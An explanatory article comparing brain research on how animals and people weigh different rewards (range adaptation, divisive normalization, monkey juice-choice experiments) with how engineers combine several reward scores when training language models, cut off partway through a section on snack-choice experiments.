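# What Research on Value in the Brain Suggests About Combining Different Rewards in AI

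## Putting different rewards on one scale

Animals and artificial learning systems both have to weigh different goals against each other. An animal needs water, food and safety, and a company training a chatbot wants it to be accurate, well organized and brief. Neuroscientists study how brains weigh such goals, mostly by recording neurons while an animal or a person makes choices. Machine-learning engineers have to write a formula that combines several scores into one. The two fields have arrived at similar arithmetic for partly different reasons, so errors that researchers have documented in one may be worth looking for in the other.

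In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty a choice between water and salted liquid food. Each mouse had its head held still in front of two equally reachable spouts, one for each reward. An odor signaled that a reward was available, and the mouse's first lick decided which one it got. Thirstier mice chose water more often. But the mice stayed with one spout for long runs and then switched abruptly, instead of weighing hunger against thirst afresh on each trial. Their previous choice predicted the next one better than the two needs did, and when the needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about treating any single choice as the result of comparing values.

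Engineers face the same problem when they train AI. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Depending on the task, the scores covered correctness, format and length. In one task, where the model had to call outside software, the format score was 0 or 1 and the correctness score ran from −3 to 3. If the two are added, going from the worst score to the best raises the total by six points for correctness but only one for format. Correctness then counts six times as much because of the ranges of the scores, even if nobody decided that it should. A brevity score that subtracted one point per word would outweigh both.

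### Reward, value and currency

In neuroscience, "reward" usually means the thing delivered, such as a quantity of juice, while in machine learning it means a number that training is designed to increase. Subjective value is how much an option is worth to a particular chooser, which researchers infer from choices or bids. It need not be proportional to quantity. In *Efficient coding and the neural representation of value*, Louie and Glimcher (2012) give the example of a person for whom ten apples may be worth less than ten times as much as one. They interpret the evidence as showing that reward-related brain activity follows subjective value more closely than the objective amount.

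Choices alone don't reveal the scale a brain uses to represent value. Louie and Glimcher point out that firing rates of 10, 20 and 30 spikes per second for three options would produce the same preferences as rates of 50, 100 and 150. Distinguishing between such scales requires recording from the neurons.

The common currency hypothesis holds that the brain expresses unlike goods on one shared scale in order to compare them. Recordings from monkeys choosing between juices support it, though some neuroscientists doubt that brains compute such a scale by default and think that simple rules, with no values in them, could produce many choices. A composite reward is the engineered counterpart, and there the shared scale exists by construction. It is usually a weighted sum of separate rewards:

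$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Adding rewards together lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Engineers can prevent this by rewarding an answer only when it meets every goal. *LANG* (2026), a method for training models to reason in many languages, gives a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct, properly formatted and in the language of the question, and 0 otherwise. This removes the need to weight the three goals against each other, but an answer with one fault scores the same as an answer with three.

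### Why neurons rescale

A neuron signals by firing brief electrical spikes. It needs a few milliseconds to recover after each one, so even the fast cells of the neocortex rarely exceed 500 or 600 spikes per second, according to Brochard and Daunizeau (2024), in *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*. Spikes come in whole numbers, and random noise blurs small differences in rate. They also take a lot of energy. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* estimates that one spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and that signaling uses about half of the neocortex's energy.

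Suppose noise limits a neuron to ten distinguishable levels of firing. If those levels cover rewards from 0 to 100 drops of juice, the neuron responds the same way to 2 drops as to 6. If they cover 0 to 10 drops, it distinguishes 2 from 6 but gives the same maximal response to 20 drops as to 90. No fixed range works well in both poor and rich environments, but a neuron can handle each in turn by adjusting the steepness of its response to fit the rewards currently on offer (range adaptation).

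The general idea behind this reasoning comes from the physiologist Horace Barlow's work on the senses. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that relays along sensory pathways recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing relatively little information. Redundancy here is the fraction of a channel's capacity that the message leaves unused. According to this efficient coding hypothesis, neurons fit their limited signals to regularities in their input and avoid signaling what later stages could already predict. Barlow assumed noiseless pathways for simplicity but acknowledged that this was too simple. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, withdrew the emphasis on compression but maintained that statistical structure is important. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibers, but the first visual area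 of the cortex has perhaps a billion neurons, which is hard to reconcile with a system built to use few neurons.

Later versions of the hypothesis treat coding as an optimization problem, in which neurons carry as much information as possible within limits on firing, noise and energy. The textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* works through the simplest case. A neuron with M distinguishable response levels can carry at most log₂ M bits per sample (about 3.3 bits for ten levels), and with negligible noise it reaches that maximum when it uses every level equally often. Its response must then be steepest where inputs are most common. Simon Laughlin found this pattern in the blowfly's eye in 1981. The response curve of certain cells matched the distribution of contrasts in the fly's natural surroundings, with no free parameters. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal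 sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026) reviews models that also account for energy use, in which a penalty on each spike shifts the best code toward lower firing rates.

Louie and Glimcher extended the argument from the senses to value, suggesting that circuits for choice and for storing value are tuned to the distributions of value they encounter, much as the eye is tuned to light. The analogy is reasonable, but discarding absolute levels may do more harm in choice than in vision. The eye loses little by discarding absolute brightness, because a reader needs the contrast between a letter and the page, whereas a chooser may need absolute value to trade water against food. Efficient coding gives a reason to expect good discrimination within a setting, but it doesn't guarantee that the exchange rate between goods stays the same across settings.

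The biological argument also applies only partly to machines. A computer can store a reward of 3 or 3 million without using energy on spikes, and it has no ceiling comparable to a neuron's maximum firing rate. Engineers rescale rewards mainly because their size affects the size of each training update, and very large or erratic updates can destabilize learning. Liu and colleagues, for example, add a final rescaling step so that the training signal does not grow with the number of rewards, and they report that runs without it occasionally failed.

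### Three formulas

Every rescaling rule needs a comparison set, meaning the present or recent options or outcomes whose values set the scale for judging another. Three rules are common in the literature.

Divisive normalization divides an option's value by a constant plus the summed value of the comparison set, which normally includes the option itself:

$$R_i = r_{\max}\,\frac{v_i}{\sigma + \sum_j v_j}$$

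Here v is value, r_max is the maximum response, and σ is the semisaturation constant. For an option on its own, σ is the value that produces half the maximum response, so with a small σ the response saturates at lower values. The constant also prevents division by zero (Louie and Glimcher, 2019, *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience*). David Heeger devised the rule in the early 1990s for neurons in the visual cortex. Fuller versions raise the values to a power and add a term for baseline firing. In another variant, σ depends on recent rewards, so the comparison set includes past rewards as well as current options (Louie, Glimcher and Webb, 2015, *Adaptive neural coding*).

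Range normalization gives an option's position between the lowest and highest values in the comparison set:

$$N_i = \frac{v_i - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

Standardization subtracts the mean of the comparison set and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread:

$$z_i = \frac{v_i - \operatorname{mean}(v)}{\operatorname{sd}(v)}$$

This last rule is the common one in language-model training, where the comparison set is usually a group of the model's answers to the same question.

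Take three options worth 2, 4 and 12, and set r_max to 1 and σ to 2.

| Raw value | Divisive normalization | Range normalization | Standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.93 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.46 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.39 |

All three rules keep the order of the options but discard different information. Adding 10 to every value leaves the range-normalized and standardized numbers unchanged, while the divisively normalized ones become 0.24, 0.28 and 0.44. Range normalization and standardization therefore erase any difference between a good set of options and a poor one. For example, the lowest option scores 0 under range normalization whether it is pleasant or dreadful. If all the options are equal, both rules divide zero by zero, so programmers have to choose an output, commonly zero.

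Divisive normalization keeps some information about the overall level, but it has trouble with negative numbers. A correctness score that runs from −3 to 3, for example, could make the denominator zero. The normalized values also depend on the number of options. Adding a fourth option worth 7 to the other three lowers the best option's value from 0.60 to 0.44, although its range-normalized value stays at 1. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) based its experiments on this difference, because the two rules make nearly the same predictions in many other designs.

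### Bounded, adaptive and concave

Three properties of a reward signal are easy to confuse. A signal is bounded if its output has fixed limits. It is adaptive if its scale changes with circumstances, so that the same raw reward can produce different outputs. It is concave if each further unit of raw reward adds less to the output than the one before. The examples below show that a signal can have any one of these properties without the other two.

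| Signal | Bounded | Adaptive | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail score of 0 or 1 | yes | no | no |
| Reward minus the group's mean | no | yes | no |
| Square root of the reward | no | no | yes |
| Range normalization | yes | yes | no |
| v / (σ + v), with σ fixed | yes | no | yes |
| Divisive normalization over a choice set | yes | yes | yes |

The square root of a reward has no upper limit, but raising the reward from 100 to 101 adds much less than raising it from 0 to 1. Range normalization has limits at 0 and 1 and is a straight line between them. The entry for divisive normalization holds for the formula as written above. Squaring the values first, as models of the visual cortex often do, makes the curve bend upward before it levels off. Standardization has no single limit for groups of every size, but in a group of G values, none can exceed the square root of G − 1, so the figure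 of 1.39 in the first table was close to its maximum of 1.41.

A signal that never falls as reward increases and has an upper limit must eventually flatten, so on a fixed scale it tends to look concave near the top. Adaptation undoes this if the scale stretches whenever richer options appear, because the best available option then always gets the strongest response. A limit on a neuron's firing therefore doesn't limit how much reward an animal will seek. Similarly, range-normalizing a training reward keeps the numbers small but doesn't make the system settle for enough. A saturating reward differs because it levels off on a fixed scale, so further improvement adds little or nothing.

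### Irrelevant alternatives and effective weight

Theories of rational choice generally include the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the preference between two options should not depend on which other options are present. Rescaling can violate this principle in two ways.

With only the options worth 12 and 4 on offer, divisive normalization puts their outputs 0.44 apart. Adding the option worth 2 narrows the gap to 0.40. The order stays the same, so a noiseless chooser would behave as before, but a noisy one will pick the worse of the two slightly more often. Louie and colleagues derive this prediction from the formula.

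The other arises without noise, when a system rescales each component of an option separately and then adds the results. Suppose a composite reward gives correctness a weight of 2 and format a weight of 1. Answer A scores 3 for correctness and 0 for format, and answer B scores 1 for each. After range-normalizing each component across the two answers, A wins by 2 to 1. Adding answer C, which scores −3 and 0 and is worse than B on both counts, stretches the range of correctness from 2 points to 6. This moves B's correctness from the bottom of the scale to two-thirds of the way up. A still totals 2, but B now totals 2.33 and wins.

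The reversal comes from a change in effective weight, which is the influence that one raw unit of a reward has on the combined signal after all rescaling. Before C was added, one raw point of correctness contributed 1 to the total (a weight of 2 divided by a range of 2). Afterwards it contributed a third. A raw point of format contributed 1 in both cases, and the assigned weights did not change. Standardizing each component has a similar effect. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) uses in a derivation the fact that multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves its standardized value unchanged. Multiplying a reward by 100 to emphasize it therefore has no effect if the reward is then standardized.

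Effective weight is an exchange rate between rewards, which is different from a reward's importance. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) shows this for composite indicators, the weighted scores behind many published rankings. The weights in a sum measure how much of one component substitutes for another, while a component's influence on the ranking depends on how much it varies. In most of the indicators the paper analyzed, no set of weights would have given the components their intended importance. Standardizing the components first does not fully solve the problem, because correlations between them still change their shares of the variance, as *Purely analytic composites* (2026) notes. In the extreme case in training, every answer in a group passes the safety check, so the safety score contributes nothing to the comparison among those answers, whatever its weight.

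### Four questions

Two systems can use the same formula and still fail in different places. Four questions help reveal these differences, whether the system is a set of neurons or a training program.

1. What sets the scale? It may be the options on offer now, the rewards of the last few minutes, the state of the body, or a constant that a designer picked. The answer determines which changes in circumstances will alter a value that ought to have stayed put.

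2. Does the system rescale whole options, their components, or the total? Dividing a total by one number leaves the exchange rates between components alone, although *CorrGRPO* (2026) warns that large-scale rewards can dominate that number and suppress the signal from smaller ones. Rescaling the components separately changes the exchange rates themselves.

3. Does anything correct for the rescaling later? Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, adapt to the range of values on offer, yet preferences do not shift along with them, which Brochard and Daunizeau call puzzling. One candidate explanation is a downstream correction, in which connections at a later stage change so as to keep trade-offs between goods the same. A training program has no such stage unless someone builds it.

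4. What errors follow? Rescaling can make close options harder to tell apart, reverse a preference when an irrelevant option appears, or carry a value learned in one setting into another where it misleads. Some of these cost a chooser almost nothing in the environment that shaped the scale and a good deal outside it.

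## Monkeys choosing between juices

Much of what neuroscientists know about how a brain trades one good against another comes from monkeys choosing between two kinds of juice. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad introduced the task, and *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual version. A monkey fixes its eyes on the center of a screen, and a group of colored squares appears on each side. The color shows the kind of juice, and the number of squares shows the number of drops. After a delay of one or two seconds, the monkey looks toward one group and receives that juice. The amounts vary from trial to trial between zero and a maximum, which the experimenters set between 2 and 10 drops and keep fixed for the session.

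Call the juice the monkey prefers A and the other one B. When the amounts are equal, the monkey generally takes A, but it will take B if there is enough of it. Plotting how often it takes B against the ratio of B to A on offer gives an S-shaped choice curve, which Rustichini and colleagues fit with

$$P(\text{choose } B) = \Phi\!\left(a_0 + a_1 \ln\frac{q_B}{q_A}\right)$$

where the q's are numbers of drops and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The relative value of the two juices, ρ = exp(−a₀/a₁), is the ratio at which the monkey takes each juice half the time. In one session it was 4.1, so that monkey treated a drop of A as worth about four drops of B. The steepness of the curve, η = a₁, measures consistency. When the curve is steep, the monkey nearly always takes whichever option is worth more at its own exchange rate. When it is shallow, the monkey often takes the lesser one. Rescaling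 in the brain could in principle disturb either quantity, but a shift in ρ would change what the monkey prefers, while a drop in η would only make it worse at getting it.

### Three kinds of cell

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, found cells whose firing followed the value of the juices, regardless of which side of the screen each juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes. The data set that Rustichini and colleagues analyzed contains 931 cells from two monkeys, and just over half of them responded differently to different offers. Three types of response account for most of this activity:

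- Offer value cells follow the value of one juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it.
- Chosen value cells follow the value of whatever the monkey takes. If ρ is 4, they fire about equally for one drop of A and four drops of B.
- Chosen juice cells indicate which juice the monkey takes, regardless of the amount.

Padoa-Schioppa's group regards the offer value cells as the main input to the decision and the other two types as its output. But assigning each cell to a single type may be too simple. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, reanalyzed recordings from 14 mice doing a version of the task with odors. This time they allowed each neuron to encode several variables, and about half encoded two or more.

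### Evidence for a common currency

Chosen value cells are the closest thing in these recordings to a common currency, since they fire similarly for different juices that are worth the same to the monkey. Across sessions with different pairs of juices, the ratio of the slopes of firing for the two juices was correlated with their relative value. In a *Correction* to their own paper, McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) considered this by far the most powerful argument against a possibility the paper had raised, that the cells respond to some physical property of the juices, such as sweetness. To produce this correlation, a code for physical properties would have to match the monkey's preferences for one pair after another.

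In people, the evidence comes mainly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024) reviews this work. In one experiment, Chib and colleagues found that activity in a single region of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, followed how much people would pay for money, trinkets and snacks. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which criticizes the common currency hypothesis, lists similar findings for smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. It also cites a study in which activity in part of this region tracked the exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

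Each point in an fMRI image pools the activity of many neurons, so overlap between the signals for two goods does not show that the same neurons respond to both. Some signals are separate even at this scale. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (2024) reports value signals for sounds and for images in different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, along with more general value signals.

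### The case against economic value in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the firing of many neurons correlates with value but doubt that the neurons encode it. They define value as a single number for each option, on a common scale that does not depend on the alternatives. Researchers infer this number from choices, so anything else that influences choice, such as attention or the vigor of a planned movement, will correlate with it too. Few experiments use more than a handful of options, so even among cells that respond only to the identity of each option, a few would happen to fire most for the best one and least for the worst, and would appear to encode value.

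Hayden and Niv also raise an objection about rescaling. In recordings that Tremblay and Schultz published in 1999, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This could be range adaptation, but Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to say that the cells signal a relative preference, which would mean the comparison has already happened somewhere else.

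They also argue that an animal can choose well without storing values. It might compare options on one feature and move to another only if the first doesn't decide between them. Or it might learn like an "actor-critic" algorithm, in which a component called the actor adjusts only its tendency to take each action. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes one of the best actions, but its tendencies don't reflect that the second action yields more than the first, or that the fourth yields as much as the third.

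The objection about relative preference does not fit offer value cells well. Rustichini and colleagues report that the firing of cells associated with one juice does not depend on the type or amount of the other juice offered in the same trial. A signal of relative preference would depend on both. (Neurons in the parietal cortex do respond less to an option when it is offered alongside valuable alternatives, in line with divisive normalization.) Offer value cells instead adapt to the range of amounts of their own juice over many trials.

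Experiments that interfere with the cells test whether their activity influences choices or is only correlated with them. Ballesta and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, passed electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. Weak current raised the subjective value of offers and biased choices in a predictable direction, while strong current made choices more variable. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to silence the corresponding area in seven mice. Relative values became erratic and choice curves became shallower in all seven. The same light had no appreciable effect on three control mice whose neurons did not respond to it.

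Results in rats have differed. Kuwabara and colleagues note that silencing the same area did not disrupt rats' choices in a similar juice task, and *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no effect from silencing a neighboring area. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They present an alternative view in which the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of the task, which the brain can use to predict values and other things.

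Recent recordings have not settled the argument. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, offered monkeys gambles that differed in the size and probability of the reward. Neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, responded equally to gambles between which the monkeys were indifferent, as a common scale would require. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, found something closer to Hayden and Niv's view. Their monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in probability of delivery, with a separate bar on the screen for each attribute. Of 322 orbitofrontal neurons, only about 10% at any moment followed both attributes of the chosen drink as a combined value would, while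 20% to 30% followed a single attribute. Firing for the attribute the monkey was looking at was lower when the other drink was better on that attribute, which suggests that the cells compare sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. The separate bars may have encouraged this, whereas in the juice task one group of squares shows both kind and amount. Elston and Wallis (2025), in *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, found that when the value of options depended on a hidden or signaled state, many orbitofrontal neurons coded value in one state but not the other.

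*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) defends the hypothesis by citing converging evidence from behavior, response times, computational models and brain imaging. This convergence addresses doubts about any single method, but it is a weaker answer to Hayden and Niv's complaint that researchers calibrate their measures of value against choices in the first place. As a stricter test, Hayden and Niv propose checking whether two offers of 0.05 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, produce the same pattern of firing as a single offer of 0.10 ml. To their knowledge, nobody had done this by 2021. Even so, a region could encode value and still fail this test if the brain uses different scales for single items and bundles. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025), an fMRI study of people valuing both, starts from that hypothesis.

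The evidence supports only part of the hypothesis. Some orbitofrontal cells encode the subjective value of juices, and their activity probably influences choices in monkeys and mice. It is much less certain that the same cells encode the value of safety or company on the same scale, because these recordings involved little besides drinks.

### Range adaptation and the bias it should cause

An offer value cell responds almost linearly, so each extra drop of juice changes its firing by about the same amount. The slope adapts to the range of amounts offered in the session. If the amounts of a juice run from 0 to 10 drops, each drop has roughly half the effect it has when they run from 0 to 5. Cox and Kable (2014), in *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, found evidence of the same pattern in people choosing between immediate and delayed payments.

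Most models of this kind of decision assume that the brain compares the firing of the A cells with that of the B cells. Combined with range adaptation, this assumption leads to the odd prediction that the relative value of the juices depends on the maximum amounts offered, whatever the monkey's tastes. Suppose juice A runs from 0 to 2 drops and juice B from 0 to 5. One drop of A brings the A cells halfway up their range, and 2.5 drops of B bring the B cells halfway up theirs, so the monkey should treat one drop of A as worth 2.5 drops of B. If the experimenter raises the maximum for B to 10, the B cells reach the halfway point at 5 drops, and one drop of A should be worth 5 of B. In general, the predicted value of A relative to B is Q_B/Q_A, the maximum for B divided by the maximum for A. The models predict this shift because each group of cells adapts to the range of its own juice, rather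 than both adapting to one shared range. The same shift in effective weight occurs when a program range-normalizes each component of a composite reward separately.

Rustichini and colleagues tested the prediction in 220 sessions with two monkeys. Each session had two blocks of trials, and between blocks the experimenters halved or doubled the range of one juice. They had to rule out other causes of a change in preference. Monkeys tend to value A more highly relative to B as the day goes on, presumably because they become less thirsty, so the experimenters widened a range in some sessions and narrowed it in others. Monkeys also tend to repeat their last choice and may tire of a juice, so the experimenters added trials with only one juice on offer where necessary, to keep the balance of choices and of juice drunk the same in both blocks.

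If the brain compared uncorrected firing rates, the relative value in one block should have been about twice that in the other. The average ratio between the two was 1.006, statistically indistinguishable from 1, so the monkeys' exchange rate between the juices stayed the same when the ranges changed. However, the neurons were recorded in a separate experiment, so this study did not show cells adapting and preferences holding steady in the same sessions.

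### A correction at the next stage

Rustichini and colleagues conclude that there is a downstream correction, and propose that the connections from offer value cells to the next group of neurons change in strength along with the ranges. In their model, the monkey chooses A when D is positive:

$$D = K_A\, r_{\max}\frac{q_A}{Q_A} - K_B\, r_{\max}\frac{q_B}{Q_B}$$

K_A and K_B are the strengths of the connections from the A cells and the B cells. If K_A/K_B equals ρQ_A/Q_B, the ranges cancel and D is proportional to ρq_A − q_B, which is the monkey's true preference. When the range of B doubles, each drop of B produces half as much firing, but the connections from the B cells become twice as strong relative to those from the A cells.

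Nobody has yet observed connections changing in this way during the task, but experiments by Ballesta and colleagues provide some indirect support. Weak current applied while two offers were presented biased monkeys toward the juice with the wider range of values. Suppose the current adds the same number of spikes to both groups of cells. The extra spikes would cancel out if the next stage compared raw firing rates. But if the next stage gives more weight to spikes from the cells for the juice with the wider range, as the proposed correction requires, the extra spikes favor that juice.

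The correction might also be imperfect. In the model, the settings that earn the most leave a small bias toward the juice with the wider range. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that if the connections change more slowly than the cells adapt, preferences would be biased for a while. They think this might explain some framing and anchoring effects, in which the wording of a choice or an irrelevant number influences people's judgments. PopArt, an algorithm for training game-playing agents, avoids such a delay by rescaling and compensating in the same step.

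### Why adapt at all

If a later stage undoes the effect of adaptation on preferences, it is not obvious what the animal gains from it. The answer that Rustichini and colleagues give depends on the noise in a neuron's spike count, whose variance grows in proportion to the average count. Because neurons share some of this noise, averaging over many of them does not remove it. Writing r_A and r_B for the average firing rates, the model gives

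$$P(\text{choose } A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{K_A r_A - K_B r_B}{\sqrt{\chi\,(K_A^2 r_A + K_B^2 r_B)}}\right)$$

where χ depends on how much noise the neurons share. Making all the connections ten times stronger multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by ten, so it has no effect on choices. Making the cells fire four times as much for the same offers multiplies the top by four and the bottom by only two, which doubles the fraction. A later stage can therefore correct the exchange rate, but it cannot recover precision that the cells lost by using only a small part of their range.

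If the fraction is 2 for a given pair of offers, the monkey picks the worse option about 2% of the time. If the cells fire a quarter as much, the fraction is 1 and the error rate rises to about 16%. Rustichini and colleagues prove that, for cells with straight-line responses, the expected payoff (the average value of what the monkey takes, measured by its own exchange rate) is highest when the cells adapt completely.

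The theory also predicts that choices will be less consistent when ranges are wide, because each drop then has a smaller effect on firing. In 164 sessions, choice curves were shallower when ranges were wider, with correlations of −0.41 in one monkey and −0.26 in the other. This was also true among sessions with the same pair of juices.

Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018), in *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, provide stronger evidence because they varied the recent rewards while keeping the test choices the same. Two monkeys faced identical test choices between juices, mixed in with other trials in which the amounts varied either a little or a lot around the same average. Both monkeys chose more consistently in the test trials when the surrounding amounts varied little, but their exchange rate between the juices did not change significantly.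 This agrees with the results from Rustichini and colleagues' 220 sessions.

Zimmermann and colleagues explain this with a model of divisive normalization that has two linked circuits. A fast circuit responds to the current offers, while a slow circuit accumulates activity over many trials and adds to the fast circuit's divisor. The model reproduces the effect without calculating the range or variance of the rewards.

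### Nearly straight response curves

Adaptation changes the slope of an offer value cell's response but apparently not its shape. Efficient coding predicts a curve that is steepest where offers are most common, as in Laughlin's blowflies. In one session, 68% of the 247 trials offered a single drop of juice A, so an information-maximizing cell would have used about two-thirds of its range to distinguish one drop from none. The actual responses were close to straight lines, and the slight average curvature across 447 offer value responses was in the opposite direction from the prediction.

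Cells that carry more information don't necessarily produce better choices, so Rustichini and colleagues also worked out which response would earn the monkey the most reward. Suppose one drop of A is worth two of B, and the monkey always chooses between one drop of A and some amount of B from 0 to 5 drops. The best B cell would be silent below 2 drops, fire at half its maximum at exactly 2, and fire at its maximum above that. It would not distinguish 3 drops from 5, because the monkey should choose B either way. Most sessions were structured in a way that favored step-shaped responses like this, but the cells did not respond this way.

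The monkeys lost little value because of the straight lines. Rustichini and colleagues measured lost value on a scale where 0 means always taking the better option and 1 means choosing at random. The average loss was about 0.05, and some of that must have had other causes. To estimate what would happen without adaptation, they simulated choices with shallower curves. Halving the steepness raised the loss to 0.15, and reducing the steepness to a tenth raised the loss to 0.55. Nobody knows how shallow the curves would be without adaptation, so these figures illustrate the benefit of adaptation but don't measure it.

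A straight response may also have an advantage across sessions. The best step for a B cell depends on the exchange rate with the other juice, so the step would have to move whenever that juice changed. A cell with a straight response needs no information about the other juice. Rustichini and colleagues speculate that evolution favored straight responses because they help keep preferences transitive, meaning that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

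### Incomplete adaptation

*Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) reports that cells adapted only partially to both the highest and the lowest value, whereas the account so far assumes full adaptation. The study recorded from two monkeys while the range of juice amounts changed between blocks. Partial adaptation reduces the puzzle but doesn't remove it. If doubling a range reduced a cell's slope by only a quarter, for example, uncorrected firing would shift the exchange rate by a third instead of doubling it, which is still far from the observed ratio of 1.006. The connections would also have to compensate for the actual change in slope, because doubling their strength whenever the range doubled would overcorrect.

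Because the cells adapted only partially to the lowest value, their minimum firing was higher in some ranges than in others. In simulations, a higher minimum made choices more variable and reduced the payoff. The earlier theory had assumed that baseline firing plays no part in the decision. Some offer value cells fire more as value rises, while others fire less. When Conen and Padoa-Schioppa included both types, the expected payoff was highest for ranges of intermediate value.

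Preferences may be less stable in other kinds of choice. A utility curve describes how subjective value grows with the amount of a reward. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* (2021) reports that monkeys' utility curves changed with the distribution of rewards on offer. People who learn the value of options by trial and error can also rescale those values to fit one setting, then choose the worse option because they carry the rescaled values into a new setting.

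## Adding a third option to a choice

The firing of an offer value cell does not depend on the other juice offered in the same trial. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex that helps direct eye movements, behave differently. Each responds to one patch of the visual scene, its response field, and fires more when looking there will earn a larger reward. In *Reward-value based gain control*, Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011) recorded these neurons in monkeys to test whether their firing also depends on the value of targets elsewhere on the screen.

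The monkey looked at the center of the screen while one, two or three targets appeared, each worth a different amount of water. Only the medium reward could appear in the neuron's response field. The small and large rewards appeared outside it, usually on the opposite side. A cue then indicated which target the monkey should look at. The neurons fired less for the medium reward when the other targets were worth more, although the medium reward never changed. When the response field was empty, valuable targets elsewhere pushed firing further below its resting rate.

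A version of divisive normalization with a term for baseline firing, β, describes both results:

$$R_i = r_{\max}\,\frac{v_i + \beta}{\sigma + \sum_j v_j}$$

When the response field is empty, the value in the numerator is zero but β remains, so the output still falls as the total value of the targets rises. Louie and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones: the target's share of the total value, and the difference between its value and the value elsewhere. The full rule fit the recordings best. The share rule, for example, would give zero for an empty response field whatever the other targets were worth.

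Louie, Glimcher and Webb review other recordings from the parietal and prefrontal cortex that show similar suppression. But it may not occur throughout the brain or in every task. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) reports that division described neurons in that region well when monkeys chose freely between lotteries, but poorly when only one of the two options could pay. Bavard and Palminteri think there is little evidence for division in the brain's main valuation areas, and suggest that division in the parietal cortex might reflect perception and attention. The LIP experiment can't rule this out, because the monkeys were following a cue, so their choices did not reveal how they valued the targets.

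### The same order with smaller gaps

Divisive normalization divides every option's value by the same total, so it keeps the options in the same order but narrows the gaps between them, as in the earlier example with values of 2, 4 and 12. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos, 2025) used options worth 50 and 45 points, with a third option worth either 18 or 40. The table shows these values under the two rules, with the constant σ set to zero and the maximum response set to 1.

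| Rule | Third option | Output for 50 | Output for 45 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive normalization | 18 | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.044 |
| Divisive normalization | 40 | 0.370 | 0.333 | 0.037 |
| Range normalization | 18 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Range normalization | 40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under division, increasing the third option's value from 18 to 40 raises the total from 113 to 135 and shrinks the gap between the other two options' outputs by about 16%. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 affected the comparison between those two outputs, the chooser would prefer the option worth 45 about 23% of the time, up from about 19%.

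Range normalization has the opposite effect. The third option has the lowest value in the set, so improving it narrows the range from 32 points to 10 and moves the normalized values of the top two options further apart. With noise of 0.3 on this scale, the error rate would fall from 30% to 5%. Psychologists call the third option a distractor. A distractor effect is negative when a better third option makes choices between the other two less accurate, and positive when it makes them more accurate.

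The negative effect should often be small. For example, raising σ from zero to 50 reduces the shrinkage of the gap from 16% to 12%. The effect should also weaken when the two main options are very valuable, because the third option then makes up less of the total. An experiment therefore needs many choices to detect the effect.

### Snacks and gambles

Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013) looked for the effect in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*. Forty people bid on 30 snacks in an auction whose rules made it best to bid what each snack was worth to them. They then chose among three snacks at a time, and their bids served as the snacks' values.

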